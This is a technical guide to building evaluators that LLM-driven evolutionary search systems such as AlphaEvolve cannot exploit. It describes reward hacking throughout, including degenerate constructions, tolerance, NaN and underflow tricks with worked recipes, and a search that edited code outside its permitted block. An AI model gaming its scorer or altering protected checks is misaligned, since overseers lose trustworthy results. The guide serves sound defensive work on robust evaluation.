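# Designing evaluators that LLM-driven evolutionary search cannot exploit

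## How the search works and why it finds flaws in its evaluator

LLM-driven evolutionary search uses a large language model (LLM) to improve computer programs, either to make code faster or to find better mathematical objects. The LLM rewrites an existing program thousands of times. An automatic evaluator runs each new version, checks its output and scores it, and the best-scoring versions are rewritten in turn. The best-known systems are FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than the method that had stood for 56 years.

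A candidate is a program that the model proposes. In a mathematical problem, the candidate usually outputs a construction, such as a graph or a set of points. An exploit is a candidate or construction that scores highly because of a defect in the evaluator rather than by solving the intended problem. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions.

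### The loop

Suppose the task is to build a graph on N vertices with as many edges as possible and no cycle of length four, an example that Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, use to explain FunSearch. The user writes a starting program, which can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The user also writes the evaluator, which runs the program, checks the graph for 4-cycles and returns the number of edges. Comment markers in the program fence off the evolve block, the part that the model may change. A statement of the problem in ordinary language goes into the prompt, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes. In AlphaEvolve the run then repeats six steps:

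1. The controller draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from their code, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. The LLM returns an edit, usually as pairs of text to find and text to put in its place.
4. The controller applies the edit to the parent, which produces a child.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns one or more numbers.
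6. The child enters the database along with its scores.

*OpenEvolve* (2025), the announcement of an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, traces one such run. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program put one circle in the centre and the rest in two rings, for a sum of about 1.87. By generation 10 the arrangement was hexagonal and reached 2.18, and by generation 100 it was a grid at 2.32. The final program handed the whole problem to a standard numerical optimiser and got 2.634, against 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. (The user had by then changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques, so the model did not get there entirely unaided.)

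Only the evaluator judges correctness in the basic loop. Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from the LLM, but this is true only of errors that the evaluator detects. A program with an undetected error enters the database like any other, and if its score is high, the search builds new programs from it.

### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the open versions

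*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which evolved one short function inside a fixed program. Its main result concerned cap sets, which are sets of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3. A hand-written greedy procedure, "solve", starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that does not break this rule. The LLM could rewrite only the function that assigns the priorities. With around a million samples from the model, the search found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension.

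Because of this split, the evaluator only has to count the vectors in the set. Whatever the priority function returns, "solve" never adds a forbidden vector, so the set is always valid. Ellenberg and colleagues think FunSearch is likely to be most useful in such "hard-soft" settings, where the evolved part can be imprecise because fixed code limits what it can do.

AlphaEvolve does not need a frame of this kind. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

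| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved code | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Evaluation of one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Samples from the LLM | millions | thousands |
| Prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

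Evolving hundreds of lines leaves much more room for code that does something other than solve the problem, and a richer prompt can give the model details of the scoring. An evaluator that was safe in FunSearch because "solve" did part of its work may therefore be exploitable in AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve and the similar systems that followed it all use the evaluator's score to select which programs survive. AlphaEvolve is now a product, and customers supply their own evaluation metrics (Google Cloud, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*). OpenEvolve came out within a week of the AlphaEvolve white paper. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* then beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing result with only 150 samples (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both keep the markers AlphaEvolve uses to show which code to evolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another such system.

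### Search mode and generalizer mode

Calling an LLM takes far longer than scoring a graph. If each candidate writes down only one construction, the evaluator sits idle most of the time, and plain local search may do better. Georgiev and colleagues therefore ran most of their problems in what they call search mode, where each candidate is a search program. The evaluator gives the program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best construction it finds in that time. (Novikov and colleagues give 1,000 seconds as an example.) One LLM call can then produce a search through millions of constructions. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to score best early in a run, and programs that refine an already good construction tend to score best later.

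Search mode gives exploits a second way to spread, because each candidate starts from the best construction found so far and does well only by improving on it. If an invalid construction passes the check once, every later candidate starts from it, and a sound heuristic may be unable to beat it. Deleting the program that produced the invalid construction does not help if the construction itself is still stored.

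In generalizer mode, the candidate has to solve the problem for every n, and the evaluator runs it on a range of values. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to search for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points over a finite field that contain a line in every direction. They ran each program on many large primes and averaged the normalised sizes of the resulting sets. One three-dimensional construction they found works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. A general formula like this is easier to trust because one can try to prove it. In one instance, Google's Deep Think system derived a proof, and AlphaProof turned it into a formal proof that a computer can check.

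Averaging scores over many values of n gives some protection, because a single unusually good construction barely raises the average. How much protection it gives depends on which values are chosen. Ellenberg and colleagues evolved programs that pick points from a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. In a variant that rewarded small sets to which no further point could be added, the program trained on a 16 × 16 grid did substantially better on even grid sizes than on odd ones. They advise against using test sizes that all lie in an arithmetic progression.

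### Why rare flaws turn up

Suppose a flaw is so obscure that a candidate hits it with probability p = 1/10,000, independently of all the others. The chance that N candidates all miss it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

If each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, a search that samples 10,000 candidates has about a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw. With 30,000 candidates the chance is 95 percent, and a run of a million samples, the scale of FunSearch, should produce about a hundred candidates that exploit it. An author who tests the evaluator on 50 programs before the run has only about a half percent chance of seeing the flaw. Finding no flaws by hand is therefore weak evidence that a long run won't find any.

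In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the risk from many flaws depends on the number of constructions tried rather than the number of programs. A thousand heuristics that each try a million constructions run the scoring formula on a billion of them. An estimate based on programs alone, such as the 39 percent chance that 5,000 candidates will find a flaw, can therefore understate the risk.

The search needs to find an exploit only once, because selection then spreads it. One of the selection rules in ShinkaEvolve ranks programs by score and picks the program at rank r as a parent with probability proportional to r^(−α), where α sets how strongly the rule favours high-ranked programs. With 100 programs, the top program is the parent of 19 percent of new candidates if α = 1 and 61 percent if α = 2, compared with 1 percent under a uniform draw. If the top program contains an exploit, many of its children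 keep it and fill the ranks just below. Once the ten best programs all contain the exploit, they supply 56 percent of the parents even at α = 1.

Splitting the database into islands, which are sub-populations that evolve separately, only delays the spread of an exploit. FunSearch periodically empties the half of the islands with the lowest best scores and restarts each from one of the best programs on the surviving islands. An island holding an exploit with an inflated score survives the reset, and the exploit can then seed the islands that were emptied.

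*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) audits five scorers and finds that three of them accepted programs that skip most of the task. The worst run on a transaction-scheduling problem shows how far the copying can go. Its 69 best distinct programs were all the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had that exploit's score. Finding such flaws in three of five scorers suggests that many evaluators have flaws much easier to hit than 1 in 10,000.

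Children resemble their parents, so candidates are not independent samples. If a flaw raises the score only when a candidate hits it exactly, this resemblance makes the search less likely to find it, because related candidates try much the same thing. The search is much more likely to find a flaw when a partial exploit also raises the score. Suppose an exploit needs three separate changes, each of which appears in one candidate out of 100. Blind sampling produces all three together about once in a million candidates. If each change raises the score a little on its own and selection keeps it, the search needs about 300 candidates.

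Even a tiny evaluator error can produce a false record, because genuine improvements near the true optimum are just as small. For example, one of the bounds that Novikov and colleagues improved went from 0.380926 to 0.380924, a gain of about five parts in a million.

### What a language model adds to mutation

Classical evolutionary algorithms change programs at random. Georgiev and colleagues stress that AlphaEvolve's mutations are "not random character flips" and that the LLM draws on the logic of the parent programs and on the user's advice. It can also draw on the scoring code if that code is in the prompt. Suppose the circle-packing evaluator accepts overlaps of up to 0.000001. Random mutation would find radii that are too large by about the right amount only by chance, whereas an LLM can read the tolerance in the prompt, calculate that every radius can grow by half of it, and make that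 change in a single step.

How much of the code the model sees depends on the system and the user. The sample prompt in Ellenberg and colleagues' paper contains only versions of the evolving function, without "solve" or the evaluator. In Novikov and colleagues' example for AlphaEvolve, the evaluation function is in the same file as the evolve blocks, and users can add equations and code snippets to the prompt. AlphaEvolve's prompts also list earlier programs with their scores, and ShinkaEvolve can add written feedback, so a model may work out which changes raised the score without seeing any scoring code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk of exploitation as most acute when the model works as an agent that can inspect and modify the evaluation files.

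Language models, however, mostly write programs that look like attempts at the task, while random mutation produces many meaningless programs, some of which happen to score. The independent-trials calculation therefore probably overstates the danger from accidental exploits that no programmer would write, and badly understates the danger from flaws that a careful reader could spot in the scoring code.

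### Evolved programs before language models

Evolutionary search was exploiting flawed evaluators before LLMs were involved. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. His swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's numerical integration built up and drove them through the water. Another researcher, Krcah, bred creatures for jumping and scored the greatest height of their centre of gravity, which produced some motionless towers. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, which produced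 heavy-headed poles that kicked off and somersaulted, for almost ten times the previous score. The editors picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often such exploits occur. In these cases, selection and a flawed score were enough to produce them, and a repaired score could have a new flaw.

### Where the flaws lie

Evaluator flaws fall into six classes. Lehman and colleagues have a case for each of the first five.

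- The definition of a solution. The written conditions admit something that the author never meant to allow. Physicists who were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got all the atoms on a single point, because their energy model did not exclude it.
- Arithmetic. The condition is right and the computer's numbers are wrong. In a 1997 simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, evolved controllers braked with forces so large that the stored value rolled over to zero, and zero force earned a perfect score.
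- Sampling. The evaluator checks some points or cases, and the requirement covers more. In an experiment on learning, food and poison always came in alternation, so networks that ate every second item scored as if they had learned to tell the two apart. Georgiev and colleagues met the mathematical form of this when they checked a condition such as positivity only at discrete points.
- Measurement. The evaluator measures a stand-in for the quantity that matters. One project limited the CPU time of evolved programs and got programs that slept forever, which uses none.
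- The separation of candidate from evaluator. The candidate changes something on which the score depends. One evolved program deleted the files that held the target outputs, after which the test code gave perfect marks to that program and to all its peers. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a recent relative: the search altered a function outside the evolve block, which the markers were supposed to protect. The default prompt never mentioned the markers.
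- Language models as judges. Where an LLM supplies part of the score, its mistakes are evaluator flaws like any others. Georgiev and colleagues count unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

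## Defining a valid solution so that degenerate ones score badly

A person reading a mathematical problem assumes unstated conditions, such as that the points are distinct, the function is not constant or the set is not empty, but an evaluator enforces only what its author coded. A degenerate solution meets the written conditions in a trivial or limiting way that the author did not intend. Georgiev and colleagues report that trivial solutions sometimes attracted the search, and they say that a verifier that avoids this is key to discovering new results.

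An author can look for degenerate solutions before the run:

1. List the trivial and limiting cases. The set could be empty, two points could merge, all the points could lie on one line, the figure could shrink to nothing or grow without bound, or the function could be constant. Known cases of equality belong on the list too.
2. Build each case and score it next to the best honest construction available.
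3. If a degenerate case wins or comes close, exclude it. The options are to normalise the construction, require a minimum separation, confine it to a bounded domain, project it back into the allowed set, subtract a penalty, or reject it outright.
4. Score the whole list again, because a fix can create a new degenerate case.

### Points that nearly coincide: the equidistant polygon

Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it, though that distance may differ from vertex to vertex. The AlphaEvolve team's first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve quickly put many of the points in almost the same place, so the evaluator counted their distances as equal.

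An octagon is enough to show how this works. Put four vertices in a short vertical row with spacing e, and four more in a matching row at distance 1 to the right. (A minute outward bend in each row makes the octagon strictly convex and hardly changes the numbers.) From the bottom vertex on the left, the distances to the four vertices on the right are

1, √(1 + e²), √(1 + 4e²), √(1 + 9e²) ≈ 1, 1 + e²/2, 1 + 2e², 1 + 9e²/2.

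Moving a point by e perpendicular to the line joining it to another point changes the distance between them only on the order of e². If the evaluator accepts distances that differ by less than 10⁻¹⁰, the octagon passes at all eight vertices once e falls below about 0.000005.

The repaired score, as Georgiev and colleagues describe it, has five steps:

1. Scale the polygon so that its diameter, the largest distance between two vertices, is 1.
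2. For each vertex, sort the distances to all the others and take the four consecutive ones with the smallest total gap, d₁ to d₄.
3. With d as their mean, compute the error maxᵢ max(d/dᵢ, dᵢ/d).
4. Divide the error by s², where s is the shortest side of the polygon.
5. Take the minimum over all vertices as the polygon's score.

The error formula as printed equals 1, not 0, when the four distances agree exactly, so it should be read as the excess over 1. Taken literally, it would make 1/s² the main part of the score, and the search would mostly lengthen the shortest side. The minimum in the last step picks out the worst vertex only if the errors are negated. AlphaEvolve always maximises, and Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* tells users to negate anything they want to minimise. Without the negation, the minimum would pick out the best vertex, and a polygon with a single good vertex would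 look perfect.

For the two-row octagon the excess at the worst vertex is about 2.75e². Here is how it compares with a regular octagon, where lower is better:

| Octagon | Shortest side s | Excess | Excess / s | Excess / s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.383 | 0.153 | 0.401 | 1.05 |
| Two rows, e = 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.0264 | 0.275 | 2.87 |
| Two rows, e = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.000275 | 0.0275 | 2.75 |
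| Two rows, e = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00000275 | 0.00275 | 2.75 |

Dividing by s alone still rewards clustering, because squeezing the rows by a factor of ten improves the score by a factor of ten. Dividing by s² removes this gain, and the regular octagon scores best. Bending the rows more cleverly does not help. An arc centred on one vertex makes the four distances from that vertex exactly equal, but from the next vertex, a distance e to the side, they again differ by about e². Dividing by s² therefore neither rewards nor penalises clustering. Dividing by s³ would penalise it, but would also give side length more influence over the ranking of polygons that don't cluster their vertices.

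The scaling in step 1 also prevents a candidate from improving its score just by enlarging the polygon. The excess is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the polygon's size, but s² does. Without the scaling, a candidate could improve its score a hundredfold by making the polygon ten times larger. With the diameter fixed at 1, moving one vertex very far away shrinks all the distances between the others, and s shrinks with them.

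The score can still be exploited in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. At e = 10⁻⁹ the excess is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so small that adding it to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The computed excess can then be exactly zero, and zero divided by any power of s is a perfect score, provided that the convexity test accepts rows that are straight to within rounding. Rejecting every polygon with s below a threshold such as 0.001 would prevent this, as would exact arithmetic. With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

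### Separation, bounds, projection and known equality cases

The Happy Ending problem is to find how many points in the plane guarantee that some k of them form a convex k-gon. Known constructions place 2ᵏ⁻² points without forming one. AlphaEvolve searched for an arrangement with one more point, and the evaluator counted the convex k-gons, with zero as the goal. Points on a single line would score perfectly because they form no convex polygon. The problem forbids three points on a line, but a point that misses the line by 10⁻¹⁵ satisfies that rule. Georgiev and colleagues therefore had the evaluator return minus infinity whenever two points were too close together or three points formed a triangle with too small an area.

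A threshold of this kind can also exclude good constructions, so it needs testing on known ones. Here AlphaEvolve still found 2ᵏ⁻² points with no convex k-gon for every k up to 8, so the thresholds did not exclude configurations of the best known size. With one more point, the fewest convex k-gons it reached was one. The threshold also needs a fixed scale, because enlarging a configuration a thousandfold multiplies every triangle's area by a million without changing the number of convex k-gons.

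For the problem of how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another, the fix was to bound the domain. Two cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the evaluator summed (2 − distance)² over all pairs. The limiting case is a bundle of nearly parallel cylinders. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them, so when that angle is tiny, rounding errors become large errors in the distance. Nearly parallel axes also tend to come closest far away from the rest of the arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues required all the contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100. This would reject a genuine arrangement with a contact 150 units away, but that is usually acceptable in a search for examples because the restriction cannot make a false solution pass.

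Knowing what loss to expect from a valid solution helps reveal a faulty evaluator. After removing rigid motions, n cylinders have 4n − 6 free parameters and must satisfy n(n − 1)/2 contacts. Seven cylinders have 22 parameters for 21 contacts, but eight have 26 for 28, so a loss near zero for eight would have been a reason to suspect the evaluator first. AlphaEvolve reached a loss of about 10⁻²³ for seven and got stuck at 0.003 for eight.

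Searching for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture can produce a different kind of degenerate solution, which is valid but useless. The conjecture concerns graphons, which are symmetric functions W on the unit square with values between 0 and 1 that represent very large graphs. For a bipartite graph H with m edges, it states that the density of H in W is at least pᵐ, where p is the average of W. A counterexample would have a lower density. Every constant W gives exactly pᵐ, so if the conjecture is true, a search for the lowest density relative to pᵐ can do no better than a constant. Georgiev and colleagues searched the smallest open case, where H is the complete bipartite graph on 5 + 5 vertices with a 10-cycle removed (15 edges). They penalized any W close to constant and found no counterexample.

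Such a penalty is harder to evade if it measures closeness by the variance of W rather than by the largest deviation from the average. With the largest deviation, a candidate could avoid the penalty by changing W on one tiny square, which would leave both densities almost unchanged. Either version would also push the search away from a real counterexample that happened to be nearly constant, so it is worth also recording the score without the penalty.

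Projection replaces an output that breaks a condition with a nearby one that satisfies it. The Heilbronn problem is to place n points in a region so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. When a candidate put points outside the region, the evaluator moved them onto the boundary. If two points landed on the same spot, they formed a triangle of area zero with any third point, so the score was zero. In the polygon problem, the exploits worked by merging points, so the same projection would have helped them. An evaluator that projects also has to score and store the projected points, not the ones the candidate returned.

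### Penalties against rejection

Another Erdős problem asks for n non-overlapping squares inside a unit square with the largest possible sum of side lengths. Georgiev and colleagues used the simplest rule, scoring an arrangement as minus infinity if any square stuck out or overlapped another, and otherwise as the sum. Under this rule, the search cannot trade validity for a higher score. But an arrangement with one overlap of a thousandth gets the same score as a random heap, so the score doesn't show how close an invalid arrangement is to being valid. AlphaEvolve matched the best known constructions for seven values of n between 10 and 50 and missed them for some larger values. It is unclear whether a graded penalty would have done better, since Georgiev and colleagues did not pursue the problem further.

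A penalty gives the search a direction, and its weight determines how much breaking the rules lowers the score. The Erdős squarefree problem shows how to work out this effect. It asks for the largest set A of numbers from 1 to N such that ab + 1 is divisible by a square greater than 1 for all a and b in A. One solution is the set of numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25, because ab + 1 is then always a multiple of 25. The score was |A|/N minus the number of violating pairs. (The paper's description of the score appears to reverse which pairs are violations, but the problem statement makes the correct definition clear.) Since |A|/N is never more than 1, a single violation brings the score to zero or below, so any positive score belongs to a valid set.

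If the penalty were only 1/(2N) per pair, adding a number to A that creates one violation would still raise the score, because the number adds 1/N and the violation subtracts only 1/(2N). At any weight above 1/N, deleting one member of each violating pair improves the score, so the best possible score belongs to a valid set. But runs often stop before reaching that score, and a weight between 1/N and 1 can still give an invalid set a positive score. With the full weight of 1, a positive score means the set is valid, but a large set with one bad pair ranks below the empty set, which scores zero.

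The tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad uses both methods. The task is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. The evaluator gave overlapping tiles an infinite penalty. Otherwise, the score was the number of tiles plus a penalty of |1 − u| for each row and column, where u is its number of uncovered squares. The obvious degenerate solution is one tile over the whole grid, which leaves no square uncovered in any row or column. It scores 2n + 1, only 3 worse than the 2n − 2 of an easy valid tiling. For n = 36 these scores are 73 and 70, and the true optimum is 45. If the row and column penalties had been halved, the single tile would have scored 37 and beaten the optimum.

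Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to increase the penalty weight "substantially" if AlphaEvolve ignores a constraint, and to add an instruction to the prompt if that fails. Increasing the weight is the right direction, but the page doesn't say by how much. In the squarefree problem, doubling the weight from 1/(2N) only reaches the break-even point. A better rule is to work out the most that one violation can gain and set the weight above that. An instruction in the prompt may make violations rarer, but if they still raise the score, selection will keep the ones that occur. The page also suggests two or three trial runs to calibrate the weights of sub-scores. This is reasonable where no bound exists, although the runs reveal only the trade-offs they happen to find.

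Rescaling metrics can change the penalty for a violation relative to the reward for an element without anyone noticing. Google Cloud recommends dividing each metric by its value for the initial program before applying weights. Suppose the initial program produces a set with 40 elements and 500 violating pairs. Each extra element then adds 1/40 to the score and each extra violation subtracts w/500, so adding an element that creates one violation raises the score for any weight w below 12.5. If the initial program has no violations, this method divides by zero.

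The same guide recommends weighted sums over products and quotients, because small changes in a denominator can swing the score. A weighted sum is sensible for combining, for example, accuracy with latency, but it would have been worse for the polygon. If the quantity to minimise were the excess minus w·s, the two rows at spacing 0.01 would beat the regular octagon with w = 0.1 and lose to it with w = 1, so the ranking would depend on how w was tuned. Dividing by s² needs no weight, because the exponent comes from how the degenerate case scales.

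### Partial credit and its loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues found that scoring cylinders with the continuous loss, rather than by counting how many touch, made the search faster and more successful. Randomly placed cylinders almost never touch exactly, so a count would have given nearly every early candidate the same score. Google Cloud likewise recommends dense scores over binary ones. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), an account of using AlphaEvolve on three mathematical problems, reports that without a smooth, shaped score, the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes. These sources agree, though they draw on users' experiences rather than controlled comparisons.

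A smooth score gives a near miss almost full marks. The loss of 0.003 for eight cylinders, spread evenly over 28 pairs, corresponds to an error of about 0.01 in each distance. An evaluator that allowed errors of up to 0.02 could have accepted this result as eight mutually touching cylinders, which nobody has found and which probably do not exist.

When partial credit comes from a second quantity, a bound can keep it in its place. For a game-playing program, Google Cloud suggests

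score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w < 1.

The fraction is at most 1, so all the points together are worth less than one win. This works only if the fraction covers all the matches at once. If the evaluator added up a separate fraction for each of ten matches, the points could be worth as much as nine wins with w = 0.9.

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used a similar idea with a weaker guarantee. He wanted a function that ranks each stage of a process for simplifying singular equations, so that the falling rank proves the process ends. His final score was 2 for each solved test case, minus tanh(v/10) for each case with v violations. The penalty on one case can never exceed 1, so solving a case outweighs any improvement on a single failing case, but not always improvements on several. A candidate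 that breaks one solved case with a single violation loses about 2.1, but if it also cuts three other cases from 30 violations to one, it gains about 2.7. With 100 test cases, a weight of 100 per solved case would make solving one outweigh any improvements on the others, because the other 99 penalties can't total more than 99.

Bérczi also had to loosen the definition. His first evaluator required the rank to fall at every step, and the search made almost no progress. He then required only that the rank reach a new low at least once in every five steps. This still proves what he wanted as long as the ranks are tuples of whole numbers compared entry by entry, because such ranks cannot keep reaching new lows forever. A real-valued rank could halve at every step and so fall forever without proving anything. His first successful function took real values, so in the next experiment he had the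 search evolve a rounding rule as well. Early candidates had also been degenerate in another way, because they used signals that reveal how long the process has been running, such as the number of a certain kind of component created so far. He fixed that by restricting which inputs the function could use.

### Separating the search score from the acceptance check

Partial credit is much less dangerous if nobody treats the score as proof. The search score guides selection during the run and can include penalties, weights and credit for near misses. The acceptance check is a stricter test that a result must pass before anyone claims it as a solution. It should follow the original problem statement, give no partial credit, and take the construction as input, not the score that the candidate or the search reported.

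*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system built this way. Its starting program searches with penalties, so it can pass through arrangements that break the rules on its way to a good one. A separate module holds an independent verifier. For the problems in this section, the split could look like this:

| Problem | Search score | Acceptance check |
|---|---|---|
| Equidistant polygon | negated excess / s² at the worst vertex | strictly convex, with four exactly equal distances at every vertex |
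| Happy Ending | number of convex k-gons, with minimum separations | no convex k-gon and no three points on a line, checked exactly |
| Touching cylinders | sum of (2 − distance)² | proof that an exact solution exists near the numerical one |
| Sidorenko | density relative to pᵐ, with a penalty near constants | density strictly below pᵐ, with no penalty |
| Squarefree | size of A / N minus violating pairs | every pair satisfies the condition |

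For the squarefree problem, a positive search score already implies validity, and the check is fast enough to run on every construction before the search builds later candidates from it. Such a check would be impossible for the cylinder problem. Even a loss of 10⁻²³ is not zero, and Georgiev and colleagues describe it only as a stage from which existing techniques could produce a rigorous proof. During the search, the evaluator for such a problem has to use a tolerance, the amount by which a candidate may violate a numerical condition and still pass.

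Separating the acceptance check from the search score also lets the author change the score without changing the question. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* advises mathematicians to think of the whole evaluator as "immutable mathematics", since changing it changes the meaning of the experiment. But authors often revise their scores. Bérczi ran about eleven experiments and spent more time on the test set, features and penalties than on anything else. If the acceptance check stays fixed, results from different versions of the search score remain comparable.

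Both the score and the check can still rest on a wrong definition, and testing them on a problem with a known answer is a good way to find out. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 100 graphons that trace the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density, a curve mathematicians had already worked out. Their evaluator joined the 100 points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. It soon reached a smaller area than the true curve allows, because the lines passed through combinations of densities that no graphon has. The researchers recognised the mistake from the impossible score and replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold between the points.

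## Checking numbers: tolerances, rounding and exact arithmetic

Computers round most numbers, so a check can give the wrong answer even when its condition is correct. Most evaluators allow for this with a tolerance, and a search that maximises the score tends to use all of it. This does little harm when results differ by far more than the tolerance, but results near a record often differ by less than the tolerance.

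### Rounding, cancellation, overflow and NaN

Python, like most languages, stores a decimal number as a double-precision number, or double. A double has 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits. Neighbouring doubles between 1 and 2 are 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so rounding to the nearest one causes a relative error of at most 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

| Calculation | Exact result | Result in doubles |
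|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 |
| (1 + 10⁻¹⁵) − 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ | infinity |
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ × 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0 |
| infinity − infinity | undefined | NaN |

The first row is enough to make a strict check give the wrong result. Two circles with radii 0.1 and 0.2 and centres 0.3 apart touch without overlapping, but a strict evaluator rejects them because rounding makes the sum of the radii slightly larger than the distance between the centres. With some other numbers, rounding has the opposite effect and the evaluator accepts a tiny overlap.

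The second row shows cancellation. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves a result with a large relative rounding error, here 11 percent. Evaluators do this whenever they measure a small gap, such as an overlap or the difference between two distances in a polygon with clustered points.

A double overflows to infinity above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A positive result below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ underflows to zero, and a zero can be a perfect score. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) prints a short scoring function in a prompt adapted from AlphaEvolve. The candidate supplies the heights a₁, …, aₙ of a step function, and the score to minimise is 2n · max(b) / (Σa)², where b is the convolution of the heights with themselves. Mathematicians have proved that the true score can't go below 1.28, and equal steps of any height have a true score of 2. But with 1,000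 steps of height 10⁻¹⁶³, every product of two heights is 10⁻³²⁶, which underflows, so max(b) is 0. The sum of the heights is 10⁻¹⁶⁰ and its square is 10⁻³²⁰, which a double can still hold, so the printed function returns 0. Dividing the heights by their sum before doing anything else removes this exploit.

NaN stands for "not a number", and every ordering comparison with it is false, so a check that rejects x only if it is greater than the limit lets NaN through. Suppose a circle-packing evaluator rejects a circle if it crosses a wall and rejects a pair if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. A candidate that returns 26 circles with NaN centres and radius 1,000 passes both tests and scores 26,000. A check that accepts x only if it is at most the limit rejects NaN. Testing first that every number is finite is safer still.

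The order of arguments to Python's max matters when x is NaN, because max(0.0, x) returns 0 while max(x, 0.0) returns NaN. A NaN score can also stop a search from recording improvements, because if the best score so far is NaN, no later score is greater than it.

### Twenty-six circles and three tolerances

In the 26-circle packing task, a candidate can exploit the evaluator's tolerance to increase the sum of the radii. Suppose the evaluator lets circles overlap each other and cross the walls by up to t. A candidate can take any valid packing and add t/2 to every radius. Touching circles then overlap by exactly t, and the sum rises by 26 × t/2 = 13t. At t = 10⁻⁶, the gain is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

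A candidate can gain slightly more than it would by growing the radii, which uses only half of the tolerance at the walls. If every radius in an accepted packing is reduced by t/2, the circles no longer overlap and they stick out of the square by at most t/2, so they form a valid packing of a square with side 1 + t. The best possible sum in that square is S(1 + t), where S is the best possible sum in the unit square. Reducing the radii lowers the sum by 13t, so the accepted packing scores at most S + 13t + St. Since S is about 2.636, the tolerance can add at most about 15.6t.

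Wang and colleagues list the tolerances that the systems use. Their system, ThetaEvolve, is an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve that can also train the language model during the search.

| Result for 26 circles | Sum of radii | Tolerance t | Gain of 13t |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | 0 | 0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598283 or 2.635983283 | 10⁻⁷ and 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ThetaEvolve, best score in the search | 2.6359857 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
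| ThetaEvolve, headline result | 2.63598308 | 0, after shrinking | 0 |

ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve both beat AlphaEvolve by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. This is roughly nine times the gain that a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows through larger radii, so both improvements are real. Wang and colleagues show the same thing by subtracting 10⁻⁶ from every radius, which lowers the sum of the radii by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ and still leaves their packing ahead of AlphaEvolve's.

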